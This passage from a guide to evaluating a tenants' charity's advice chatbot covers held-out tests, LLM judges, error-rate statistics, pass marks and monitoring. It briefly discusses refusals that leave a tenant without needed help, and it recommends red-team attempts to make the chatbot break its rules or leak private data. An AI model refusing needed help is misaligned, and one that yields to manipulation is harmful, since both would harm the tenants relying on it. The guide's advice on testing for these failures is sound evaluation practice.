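Liang and colleagues used 1,400 of their questions for development and 300 for checking adjustments, and kept 300 hidden until they had finalised the model, documents and prompts. They also kept closely related questions in the same group. Otherwise, the volunteer could correct the chatbot's reply to a question about changed locks, and the trustee's hidden version of the same question, with different spelling, would then only test memory. After the volunteer has seen the hidden questions, the charity can still use them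 as regression tests, but it needs new ones for its next estimate. Alaska's court system, by contrast, used the same 91 questions both to adjust its chatbot and to measure it.

A Dutch study of a support chatbot shows how much the results of automatic checks can drop on new answers. The software company AFAS had a chatbot draft replies to customers, and staff checked each draft before sending it. Lassche, Overeem and Rastogi (2024), in *Is Our Chatbot Telling Lies?*, wanted to automate part of that check. They spent a day with the support team and studied 500 notes about drafts that staff had accepted or rejected, and concluded that staff considered an answer correct if it was truthful, relevant to the question and complete. They wrote rule-based checks to estimate these qualities and adjusted them on 79 answers. The correlation between the automatic scores and the staff's ratings was 0.45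 on those answers and 0.28 on 154 new ones, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With so few answers, some of the drop could be due to chance, but a drop is to be expected after tuning.

The checks caught 55% of the answers that staff had rated completely untrue. Fransen (2026), in *New framework verifies AI-generated chatbot answers*, reports that the method could save AFAS up to 15,000 working hours a year on yes-or-no questions and requests for instructions. But because the checks missed almost half of the completely untrue answers, staff would still need to read the drafts that passed, so the saving would have to come from discarding obvious mistakes early. Only one employee rated each answer, so the study didn't measure how often two employees would have agreed.

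The method Lassche and colleagues used to reach their definition would suit the charity well. Its advisers could accept or reject a hundred of the chatbot's draft replies and write a line explaining each decision. Their reasons would probably reveal standards that nobody had thought to include in the rules.

### Testing what tenants will actually use

The volunteer probably built the chatbot by typing questions into a developer's test page. Tenants will use it on a phone, through the charity's website, with a filter, links and perhaps a store of saved answers between them and the model. Any of these can spoil a good answer, so the testers should run the final test through the public page. They should start a new conversation for each question and click every link. They should also record the date, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the passages the search returned, to help them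 trace wrong answers.

Testers would need to listen to a telephone version. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a voice assistant can write the right amount or confirmation code and then say it wrongly, which a transcript doesn't show. They also varied callers' accents and background noise, which made some assistants do much worse.

Some users will try to make the chatbot misbehave. A few people who didn't build it should spend an afternoon trying to get it to break its rules or reveal private information. If the chatbot can open case files or send emails, the charity should hire a specialist to test it. The charity should treat the results as a list of weaknesses to fix and keep them separate from the accuracy score, because the testers choose the attacks they think will work.

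A chatbot that resists manipulation can still mishandle a user's honest mistake. *Large language model-powered chatbots for internationalizing student support in higher education* (2024) reports that a university's chatbot withstood every attempt to manipulate it, but confidently made up details when a tester asked about the university's poetry degree, which doesn't exist.

### What did the customisation add?

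If the chatbot gets 88% of the questions right, the charity still doesn't know whether its factsheets helped, because the model may have learned most of English tenancy law in training. To find out, the volunteer needs to put the same questions to versions of the chatbot with one part removed, and to whatever tenants use now. Suppose the results were as follows.

| Version | Right | Wrong | No answer |
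|---|---|---|---|
| The finished chatbot | 88% | 5% | 7% |
| Same model without the factsheets | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Same model without the system prompt | 89% | 9% | 2% |
| The charity's website, searched by volunteers | 72% | 6% | 22% |

Here the factsheets raise the share of right answers by 8 points and cut wrong ones by two-thirds. The system prompt reduces wrong answers by making the chatbot decline more often, not by adding to its knowledge. The chatbot is about as likely as the website to give a wrong answer, and it helps many people who would otherwise have found nothing. If the website had produced only 1% wrong answers, the charity would have to weigh the extra people helped against the extra people misled, and might reach a different decision.

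If the system prompt says "answer only from the factsheets", the model may decline every question once the factsheets are removed, so the volunteer should delete that line for the run without them. The markers shouldn't know which version produced an answer. The charity could also have an adviser answer a sample of the questions as if they had come through the helpline, and mix those answers in with the rest.

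Comparing the chatbot with a general one that tenants could use for free is also worthwhile. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot for consumer complaints in India, which legal experts compared with its underlying model and with larger general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It was more accurate than the underlying model. It was only about as accurate as the larger chatbots, but more helpful and concise. If its makers had compared it only with the underlying model, they would have overestimated what it offered to someone who already had ChatGPT.

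These runs don't show what a tenant would do after reading a reply. In the Oxford trial, people chose worse actions with a chatbot's help than the same chatbot recommended when it had all the facts. The charity could run a similar small trial by giving 20 people a description of a housing problem, letting half use the chatbot and half the website, and asking each what they would do next.

### Four marks for each answer

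Suppose a tenant has been locked out. The chatbot correctly says that the landlord has broken the law and links to the right factsheet, but it also tells the tenant to break the door down. If the charity gave equal points for correctness, support from sources, safety and the decision to answer, this reply would score 75% despite failing on safety. Separate marks are more useful because they show that failure.

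For each question, the advisers should write a rubric, a short list of what markers must look for. To be marked correct, a reply to the lockout question must explain that a landlord normally needs a court order. To mark support, the marker opens the linked factsheet and checks that it contains each claim a tenant might act on. The harm mark records what could happen to a tenant who followed the reply, perhaps as "none", "could lose time or money" or "could lose home or be injured". The abstention mark records whether the chatbot was right to answer or refuse. A refusal is wrong if the factsheet had the information.

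Liang and colleagues marked replies in a similar way. They also defined serious failures, including a made-up citation, law from the wrong place, an unsupported deadline and a dangerous omission. A reply with even one serious failure did not count as trustworthy. They used the 300 hidden questions to test five versions of a system built on the same small model, each with more safeguards than the last.

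| Version | Right conclusion | Trustworthy reply | Serious failure | Claims supported by sources | Right kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| Also checks that sources apply | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| Also builds the reply from chosen evidence | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 84.5% | 69.0% |
| Also checks claims against citations | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 91.2% | 69.0% |
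| Also chooses whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 92.0% | 88.7% |

The safeguards cut the number of replies with a serious failure from 62 to 17, although the first column shows almost no improvement. The exact percentages matter less, because the model, Llama 3.1 8B, is now old. The marking also seems to have been looser than the definitions suggest. The fourth version gave the expected kind of reply only 69% of the time, yet the researchers counted 78% of its replies as trustworthy, so they must have accepted some replies of a kind they hadn't expected.

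### Who notices which mistakes

The volunteer who built the chatbot and the advisers will notice different faults. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which scientists, mostly at NASA, questioned a chatbot about their own papers. Two of the scientists and the system's developer labelled the faults in 68 answers. Of the 49 labels they used, 20 were common to both sides, 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. The developer noted that one answer about testing microphones lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it had left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons.

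The team grouped the faults into 20 patterns in seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and misunderstood questions. Ten other scientists then marked answers about their own papers, first without guidance, then with a checklist based on the patterns. Without guidance, all ten noticed incorrect and incomplete answers. One had asked how a type of lens component is made and got a description of its properties and uses. The scientist remarked that "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked".

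But only one of the ten noticed made-up details in citations before seeing the checklist. With it, eight did, according to the paper's table, although its text lists only five. Even experts reading about their own work seem not to check references unless prompted. The charity's advisers should therefore read each answer first without the checklist, so that it doesn't narrow what they look for, and then again with it.

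The charity's four advisers can't mark everything several times. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), the researchers marked the conversations themselves and paid four practising lawyers $100 each to review ten apiece. The lawyers judged whether the researchers had applied the rubric correctly, whether the chatbots got the law right, and whether the service met professional standards. The charity could have trained volunteers mark the answers, with advisers reviewing a sample and every answer to a dangerous question. The lawyers in the study could see the researchers' marks, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the charity should hide the volunteers' marks until the adviser has finished.

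### Two markers and their agreement

At least two people should mark the same answers without discussing them. Suppose two advisers mark 200 answers as right or wrong. They both call 170 right and 12 wrong. The first alone calls another 10 wrong, and the second alone another 8. They agree on 182 answers, or 91%, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because two people who rarely call anything wrong will often agree by chance.

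Cohen's kappa, which the Penda researchers used for their doctors, corrects for agreement by chance. The first adviser called 11% of the answers wrong and the second 10%. If they had marked at random at those rates, both would have said "wrong" 0.11 × 0.10 = 1.1% of the time and "right" 0.89 × 0.90 = 80.1% of the time, so they would have agreed on 81.2% of the answers.

κ = (0.91 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.52

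A kappa of 0.52 shows only moderate agreement. The advisers agreed on only 12 of the 30 answers that at least one of them marked wrong. Liang and colleagues' two legal experts had an average kappa of 0.78, which suggests that tenancy answers can be marked fairly consistently with a clear rubric.

The advisers should calculate kappa separately for each of the four marks before they discuss their differences. Then they should go through the 18 disputed answers. An adviser who missed something can correct their mark. If both have a reasonable case, the rubric is probably unclear, and they should rewrite it and mark the affected answers again. Some disputes will remain, and the charity could count an answer as unsafe if either adviser thinks it could lead to someone losing their home.

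### Can a language model do the marking?

An automatic judge is a language model that marks another model's answers. It can mark thousands in an afternoon for very little money, so the charity will be tempted to use one. The charity doesn't need one for simple facts, because ordinary software can check whether a reply contains the emergency number or whether a link works.

How well LLM judges agree with experts depends heavily on what they are marking. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement in many settings. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives agreement scores of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks with little room for interpretation, and 0.64 to 0.79 for marking texts such as summaries and reports. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed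 with each other, which may mean only that the doctors often disagreed. Bogavelli and colleagues developed judges for four narrow criteria and revised their instructions over several rounds, reaching kappas of 0.78 to 0.85 against human markers.

Judges seem to be much worse at noticing what an answer has left out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models as judges of whether medical answers were complete. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges ranked them correctly between 49% and 66% of the time, depending on the set-up; chance would give 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician's reason was a missing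 warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge's was a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

The strongest judge in that study was GPT-5 Mini, so current models may do better. For one of the two datasets, the "clinician" verdicts also came from a model applying criteria that clinicians had written. But the charity should be cautious, because a reply that leaves out a deadline could cause a tenant to lose their case. A narrower question such as "does the reply mention the deadline?" should be easier for a judge. The advisers would have to write these questions themselves, because the judges in DeLucia and colleagues' study did no better than chance with checklists written by a model.

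DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, chose between two chatbot answers and matched people's choice 85% of the time. The study also found that model judges tend to rate longer answers and their own answers higher, and that the order of the answers can affect their choice. The charity can reduce these biases by using a judge from a different company than the chatbot's model, and by showing it each pair of answers in both orders.

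AI judges are also often too lenient. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, note that several studies have found judges too ready to call an answer faithful, and that giving the judge a reference answer helps. But a reference answer isn't always enough. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis when it marked AI models' attempts at a Polish legal exam. It gave the best attempt 90 points and the worst 85, while the official committee's marks for a strong and a weak attempt were 29 points apart.

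A judge can also contradict itself. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert and were less consistent than the expert, though the figures are rough because it used only 30 documents. The charity should therefore test its judge against the advisers' marks. A judge that is good at spotting wrong facts may still be bad at spotting danger, so the charity should test each criterion separately, as *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends.

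### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose the judge marks 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and flags 8% as wrong. The charity has already compared the judge with its advisers, and found that it catches 80% of real errors and passes 97% of good answers. The 8% therefore leaves out some real errors and includes some good answers. If *E* is the true error rate, *C* is the share of errors that the judge catches and *A* is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

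*F* = *C* × *E* + *A* × (1 − *E*)

and solving for *E* gives

*E* = (*F* − *A*) / (*C* − *A*) = (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 6.5%

About 65 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge catches 52 of them and misses 13. It also flags 28 of the 935 good answers, for a total of 80 flags. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, but write it in terms of right answers instead of wrong ones.

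The correction can also raise the figure. With this judge, the raw count is too high when the true error rate is below 13% and too low when it is above. If the version without factsheets really got 20% wrong, the judge would flag only 18.4%. The raw counts would therefore understate the difference between the two versions.

The accuracy of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of *C* and *A*. Suppose the advisers had tested the judge on 50 wrong answers and 100 good ones, and it had caught 40 of the wrong ones and passed 97 of the good ones. Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error then gives a 95% range for the true error rate of about 0.2% to 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of *A*, because most of the chatbot's answers are good and a small change in *A* therefore has a large effect. Under Lee and colleagues' method, the advisers would test a judge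 like this one on four or five good answers for every wrong one.

If the advisers instead marked 150 randomly chosen answers themselves and found 10 wrong, the range would be about 4% to 12%, which is narrower and doesn't require a judge. When Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, marking by people alone gave more precise results than any judge did after correction, for the same amount of human work. On an easier test, using a judge gave more precise results than marking by people alone.

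It's also hard to find 50 wrong answers when only 6.5% are wrong. The charity could take them from the version without factsheets, since the correction allows for a sample with an unusually high share of errors. But the correction assumes that the judge catches the same proportion of errors in both versions, and mistakes made without factsheets may be easier to spot than subtle misreadings of a factsheet. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch like this can bias the result without any sign in the statistics.

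For a charity of this size, an automatic judge is probably more useful for finding bad answers than for estimating how many there are. The advisers could find 52 errors in a few hours by reading the 80 flagged answers. To find any of the other 13, they would have to read some of the 920 answers that the judge had passed, starting with those to the dangerous questions.

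## How many test questions are enough, and what should the pass mark be?

Suppose the tenants' charity puts 300 hidden questions to its chatbot and the advisers find no wrong answers. The chatbot may be perfect, or it may get one answer in 200 wrong and have been lucky. A chatbot with that error rate would get all 300 right 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). So a test with no wrong answers can't show that the error rate is zero, only that it is probably below some limit.

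### What a clean test rules out

If the chatbot gets a share *p* of questions wrong, its chance of answering *n* questions in a row correctly is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually set the upper limit on the error rate at the value of *p* where this chance is 5%, because a test with no errors would be even less likely at any higher rate.

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking logarithms gives a shortcut called the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

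| Questions, all answered correctly | Shortcut (3/*n*) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.8% | 17.1% |
| 34 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 91 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Alaska's court system tested its chatbot with 91 questions and later with 16. Even a perfect score on the 16 questions would have been compatible with an error rate of 17%. The check of Ansari found no hallucinations in 34 answers, which is compatible with a hallucination rate of about 8%.

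Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in one series and 12 in 100 in another.

Showing that an error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers. If an adviser needs ten minutes to check each one, that is 500 hours of work. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 error-free answers give only an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate. It proposes deliberately making a model fail more often, then working back to the normal rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead take the test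 queries most likely to cause a failure and use them to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. Both methods seem better suited to companies that train models than to a charity.

Good chatbots will also often fail a test that requires a perfect score. A chatbot that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 300 questions. The charity could instead ask 473 questions and allow one mistake. Passing that test would also rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence, and the same chatbot would pass 92% of the time instead of 74%. But the charity has to choose the number of questions and permitted mistakes beforehand, because adding questions after each failure until the chatbot passes would make a bad chatbot more likely to pass by luck.

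### The margin around a score

Most tests find some mistakes, so the charity also needs a range for the true accuracy. The usual formula for a 95% range is *s* ± 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach, and it works well with thousands of questions. But if a chatbot answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, even though the chatbot could still get other questions wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated many small tests and found that with 100 questions, the formula's 95% ranges contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

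For tests of this size, they recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which is

(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

If the chatbot gets 90 out of 100 right, this becomes (0.9192 ± 0.0619)/1.0384, or roughly 83% to 94%. With 900 out of 1,000, the range is 88% to 92%. Ten times as many questions make the range only about three times narrower, because its width depends on the square root of *n*.

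A score of exactly 90% therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is at least 90% accurate. For the whole Wilson interval to lie above 90%, the chatbot would have to answer 96 out of 100 questions correctly, or 919 out of 1,000. A charity that can run only a short test would need a higher percentage score.

The simple formula is still useful for planning. To measure a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, a tester needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² questions. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a guide for researchers, cites a Swedish study whose researchers expected preventable harm in 5% of hospital admissions and wanted to measure that rate to within one percentage point. The formula gives 1,825 admissions, and they planned for 2,000. The charity would need about 384 questions to measure an accuracy of around 90% to within three percentage points.

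Comparing two versions of a chatbot can take even more questions. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, even though both versions answer the same questions. Under the same assumptions, detecting an eight-point difference, like the one the charity found when it removed the factsheets, takes only about 140. Small tests can show large differences that may be due to chance. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, one set-up failed a minimum safety standard in 6 of 72 cases and another in 1 of 72, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

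### What the formulas assume

These formulas treat the test questions as independent random draws from everything users might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The charity mostly cares about the second, and can estimate it only if its test questions represent what tenants ask.

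Hand-picked questions don't give a reliable estimate of the chatbot's accuracy for ordinary tenants. If the advisers choose 100 hard questions and the chatbot gets 90 right, its accuracy for ordinary tenants could be 97%. If they choose easy ones, it could be 75%. Both figures are outside the Wilson interval, and asking more hand-picked questions narrows the interval without removing this error. The formulas also can't correct a faulty count, such as MyCity's accuracy figure, which left out questions the city hadn't recorded.

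Near-duplicate questions make a test look bigger than it is. If the charity's 300 questions are 60 situations worded in five ways each, and the chatbot gets either all five wordings right or all five wrong, the test has only 60 independent results. A test with no errors would then rule out error rates above 4.9%, rather than above 1%. Usually the wordings agree only partly. If a test has *n* questions, with *m* wordings of each situation and a correlation of *r* between their results, it is equivalent to roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, the charity's test is equivalent to about 300/3, or 100, independent questions.

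In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the margin of error. The test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Repeated runs of one question cause the same problem. If the volunteer asks ten questions 30 times each and gets 300 right answers, he has good evidence about those ten questions and very little about the rest of tenancy law. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models play games, calculated its margins of error with and without allowing for repetition. Allowing for it made the margins for individual models wider, by a median factor of about four.

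Repeats do help measure how the chatbot does on each question, which pass^k also depends on. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether it would refuse. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. The charity should average the repeats for each question and count the question once. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third and asking four times reduces it by half. More repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions are in the test.

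### From an error rate to a pass mark

An error rate is hard to judge until someone works out how many people it will affect. If the chatbot gets 1,000 questions a month, 5% of them are high-stakes, and it makes harmful errors on 2% of those, the charity should expect

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 harmful error a month

That is an average. About 36% of months would have none and 26% would have two or more, so the charity could learn very little from a first month with none.

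*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication and shows how much the result depends on the definition of failure. One of the models it tested, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1% of answers. Counting those as failures would add about 61 expected failures per 1,000 questions, though gibberish is unlikely to lead a tenant to do anything dangerous.

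The charity can work backwards to set its pass marks. It decides how many errors of each severity it could accept, then divides by the number of questions in which such an error could occur to get a limit on the error rate. Here is one possible set, for 1,000 questions a month. The last column gives a test that would show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the limit.

| What a wrong answer could cost the tenant | Questions a month | Acceptable errors | Highest error rate | Test to pass |
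|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their home or an injury | 50 | 1 every six months | 0.33% | No errors in 900 |
| Time or money | 250 | 5 a month | 2% | At most 3 errors in 386 |
| Very little | 700 | 35 a month | 5% | At most 4 errors in 181 |

How many errors of each kind to accept is a moral judgement, and the charity's trustees should make it before they see any results. A single pass mark would hide that judgement. If 5% of the test questions were dangerous, a chatbot that got all of those wrong and everything else right would still be 95% accurate.

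The top row follows the rule of three. If the charity will accept one error in a given period, the chatbot must answer about three times as many test questions without an error as it will get relevant questions in that period. It will get 300 dangerous questions in six months, so the test needs 900 questions if the charity will accept one error in that time. If it will accept only one error a year, the test needs 1,800.

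Few charities could write and mark that many, but they could let the chatbot answer fewer dangerous questions. If software recognised 40 of the 50 each month and passed them to an adviser, the chatbot would receive only 60 in six months, and about 180 clean answers would be enough. The 180 test questions would have to resemble the ones the software misses, which are likely to be oddly worded.

### Testing dangerous questions more heavily

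Of 300 random questions, only about 15 would be high-stakes, and 15 answers without errors would rule out only error rates above 18% on such questions. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes about side effects that don't appear in a drug trial. If the charity instead tests 150 high-stakes questions and 150 ordinary ones, and finds no errors in the high-stakes answers, it can rule out error rates above 2% on those questions.

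The combined score then no longer describes ordinary use, so the charity has to reweight it. Suppose the chatbot gets 12 of the 150 dangerous questions wrong (8%) and 3 of the 150 ordinary ones (2%). The raw error rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%. But dangerous questions are only 5% of real use, so the rate that users will experience is

0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.3%

The charity should publish both the 2.3% and the 8%, because the lower figure alone would falsely reassure someone whose landlord has just changed the locks. The overall figure is slightly less precise than one from 300 random questions, but that seems worth accepting to learn about the dangerous questions. Within each half, the questions should still be as close as possible to a random sample of what tenants ask.

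The weights are estimates too. If the charity got its 5% by finding 15 dangerous questions among 300 in its inbox, the true share could be from 3% to 8%. With a 2% harmful error rate on those questions, the charity would expect between 0.6 and 1.6 harmful errors a month.

### Perfection, an adviser or no help

The charity can reasonably demand perfection for some answers. A program can supply the correct emergency number every time, so the charity has no reason to accept a chatbot that sometimes gets it wrong. There is also a case for demanding perfection more widely, because one chatbot can give the same bad advice to hundreds of people before anyone notices. But no finite test can show that an error rate is zero, so a charity that insisted on perfection could never launch a chatbot, even one that made fewer mistakes than its advisers.

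A trained adviser is a fairer comparison for most questions, because tenants already rely on the charity's advisers. But the charity would have to measure how often its advisers are right, because an assumption could be very wrong. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports on 167 test calls to the tax agency's helplines. Staff answered general questions accurately 56% of the time on benefits and 54% on business taxes, but only 17% of the time on individual taxes. Staff were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* (2025).

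A chatbot that answered 70% of those general questions correctly would easily outperform the helpline but still mislead many people. A weak human service is therefore a poor reason to set a low pass mark, though it is a good reason to improve the service. The comparison also needs enough data on human performance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends that human baselines be statistically robust.

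The strongest reason for comparing a chatbot with getting no help is that many people can't reach an adviser. The Auditor General of Canada found that in 2024–25 the Canadian agency sent about 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering callers the chance to speak to a person, and that callers who chose to speak to someone waited 31 minutes on average.

Doing nothing can be more dangerous than following imperfect advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on doctors' real requests for a specialist's opinion, along with 1,000 variants. Following a system's advice carried a risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

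Doing nothing was probably worse for these patients than for most chatbot users, though, because their doctors had already decided to ask a specialist. Few people do nothing, either. In the Oxford trial, people using their normal methods chose the right action about as often as those with a chatbot. For the charity, "no help" should therefore mean whatever tenants would do without the chatbot, such as searching the web or asking a friend.

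The right comparison also depends on who uses the chatbot. Suppose it has 1,000 users. Without it, 200 of them would have called an adviser, who gives harmful advice 1% of the time. The other 800 would have searched the web and made a harmful mistake 6% of the time. In total, 50 people would have been misled (2 callers and 48 searchers). A chatbot that makes harmful errors 3% of the time would reduce the total to 30, but among the 200 who would have called, the number would rise from 2 to 6. The charity could reasonably launch this chatbot, but it should keep the helpline open and easy to find.

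For dangerous questions, the chatbot should probably have to do at least as well as an adviser or refer the tenant to one. For other questions, it probably only needs to do clearly better than the tenant's realistic alternative.

### Answering more questions or making fewer mistakes

A chatbot can nearly always make fewer mistakes by declining to answer more often. Suppose the volunteer can set how confident the chatbot must be before it answers, and gets the following results for 1,000 questions.

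| Setting | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Decline the least certain 10% | 850 | 50 | 100 | 5.6% |
| Decline the least certain 25% | 730 | 20 | 250 | 2.7% |
| Decline the least certain 50% | 495 | 5 | 500 | 1% |

At the last setting, the charity could advertise 99% accuracy, but half of the tenants would get no answer. Each step also loses more right answers for every wrong one it prevents. Declining the first 100 questions prevents 50 wrong answers and loses 50 right ones. Declining the next 150 prevents 30 wrong answers and loses 120 right ones, and the last step prevents 15 and loses 235.

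The charity can use the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues to choose how many questions the chatbot should decline. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses less than one, the chatbot should answer everything. It should decline 10% of questions if a wrong answer loses between 1 and 4 points, 25% if it loses between 4 and about 16, and half if it loses more. The best setting for questions about deposits may therefore be far too lenient for questions about eviction, where a wrong answer can do more harm.

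Under that rule a refusal scores zero, which is right only if it leaves the tenant no worse off. A tenant who faces eviction tomorrow and gets "I can't help with that" may lose their home. Such a refusal leaves out advice the tenant needs, and Wu and colleagues found that omissions caused more than 80% of the severe errors in the medical cases. The charity should therefore count a refusal without a referral as a harmful error when the question is dangerous.

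The volunteer also has to make a table like this from the chatbot's results on the charity's own questions, because declining the least certain answers helps only if wrong answers tend to be uncertain. In the radiology study, models were often almost as consistent on dangerous errors as on correct answers. With a chatbot like that, a stricter setting would mostly remove right answers.

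## What has to be checked after launch?

The tenants' charity tested one version of its chatbot, using last month's questions and factsheets. The chatbot, the questions and the factsheets can all change after launch, sometimes without anyone at the charity noticing.

Suppose the chatbot passed its tests in April 2026. At that time, a private landlord in England could usually evict tenants without giving a reason once their fixed term was over. On 1 May, a new law ended these "no-fault" evictions. The charity's eviction factsheets and the answers in its marking guide were now out of date, so a chatbot that still passed the April test would have been giving tenants bad advice. Tenants also began to ask new questions, such as whether an eviction notice from March was still valid.

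The charity's own fixes can also introduce new faults. After a complaint from a tenant in Glasgow, the volunteer might add a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to ask where people live before advising them. When the next person writes in because their landlord has changed the locks, the chatbot asks where they live instead of giving them the emergency number.

### When the maker changes the model

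A model can change a great deal under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton objected that the model hadn't lost any ability. On the prime numbers, the older version mostly guessed "prime" and the newer one mostly guessed "not prime".

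Their objection matters for measuring progress in AI, but much less for deploying a chatbot. If the charity's software looks for a code in the reply and replaces it with the emergency number, a new version that puts the code in bold could break the replacement, however capable the model is.

New versions can make new mistakes on the few questions that matter most to one organisation, even though they are usually better on average. GPT 5.4, for example, followed system prompts more often than GPT 5.2 did. With Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot, however, new features seem to have introduced the harmful advice.

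A deployer can often pin the model, which means asking for an exact dated version instead of the newest one. This prevents most surprises, but only until the provider retires that version. Anthropic retired the version of Claude named in the GOV.UK record 62 days after deprecating it. In that time, a deployer has to choose a replacement, test it, adjust the prompt and test it again. The charity should put the retirement date in its calendar and start this work early.

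### A monitoring routine

For a chatbot that gets 1,000 questions a month, 50 of them dangerous, the charity's routine might look like this.

| When | What the charity does | What this is likely to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every night | Runs 30 questions that software can mark | An unannounced model change, a broken link, a missing emergency number |
| After every change | Runs the full regression test | Answers that have got worse |
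| Every working day | Reads new conversations on dangerous topics | Rare but serious mistakes |
| Every month | Marks a random 50 of the other conversations | A gradual decline, new kinds of question |
| When the law changes, and at least twice a year | Checks every factsheet and test answer | Outdated advice |
| Every three months | Switches the chatbot off as a drill | A switch that doesn't work |

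The regression test is most useful when the charity compares the old and new versions question by question. Suppose 12 of the 300 answers change, with 10 going from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 8 worse and 4 better would happen 39% of the time. In either case, an adviser should read the newly wrong answers, because one of them may be about a lockout. The volunteer should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change even when the chatbot stays the same.

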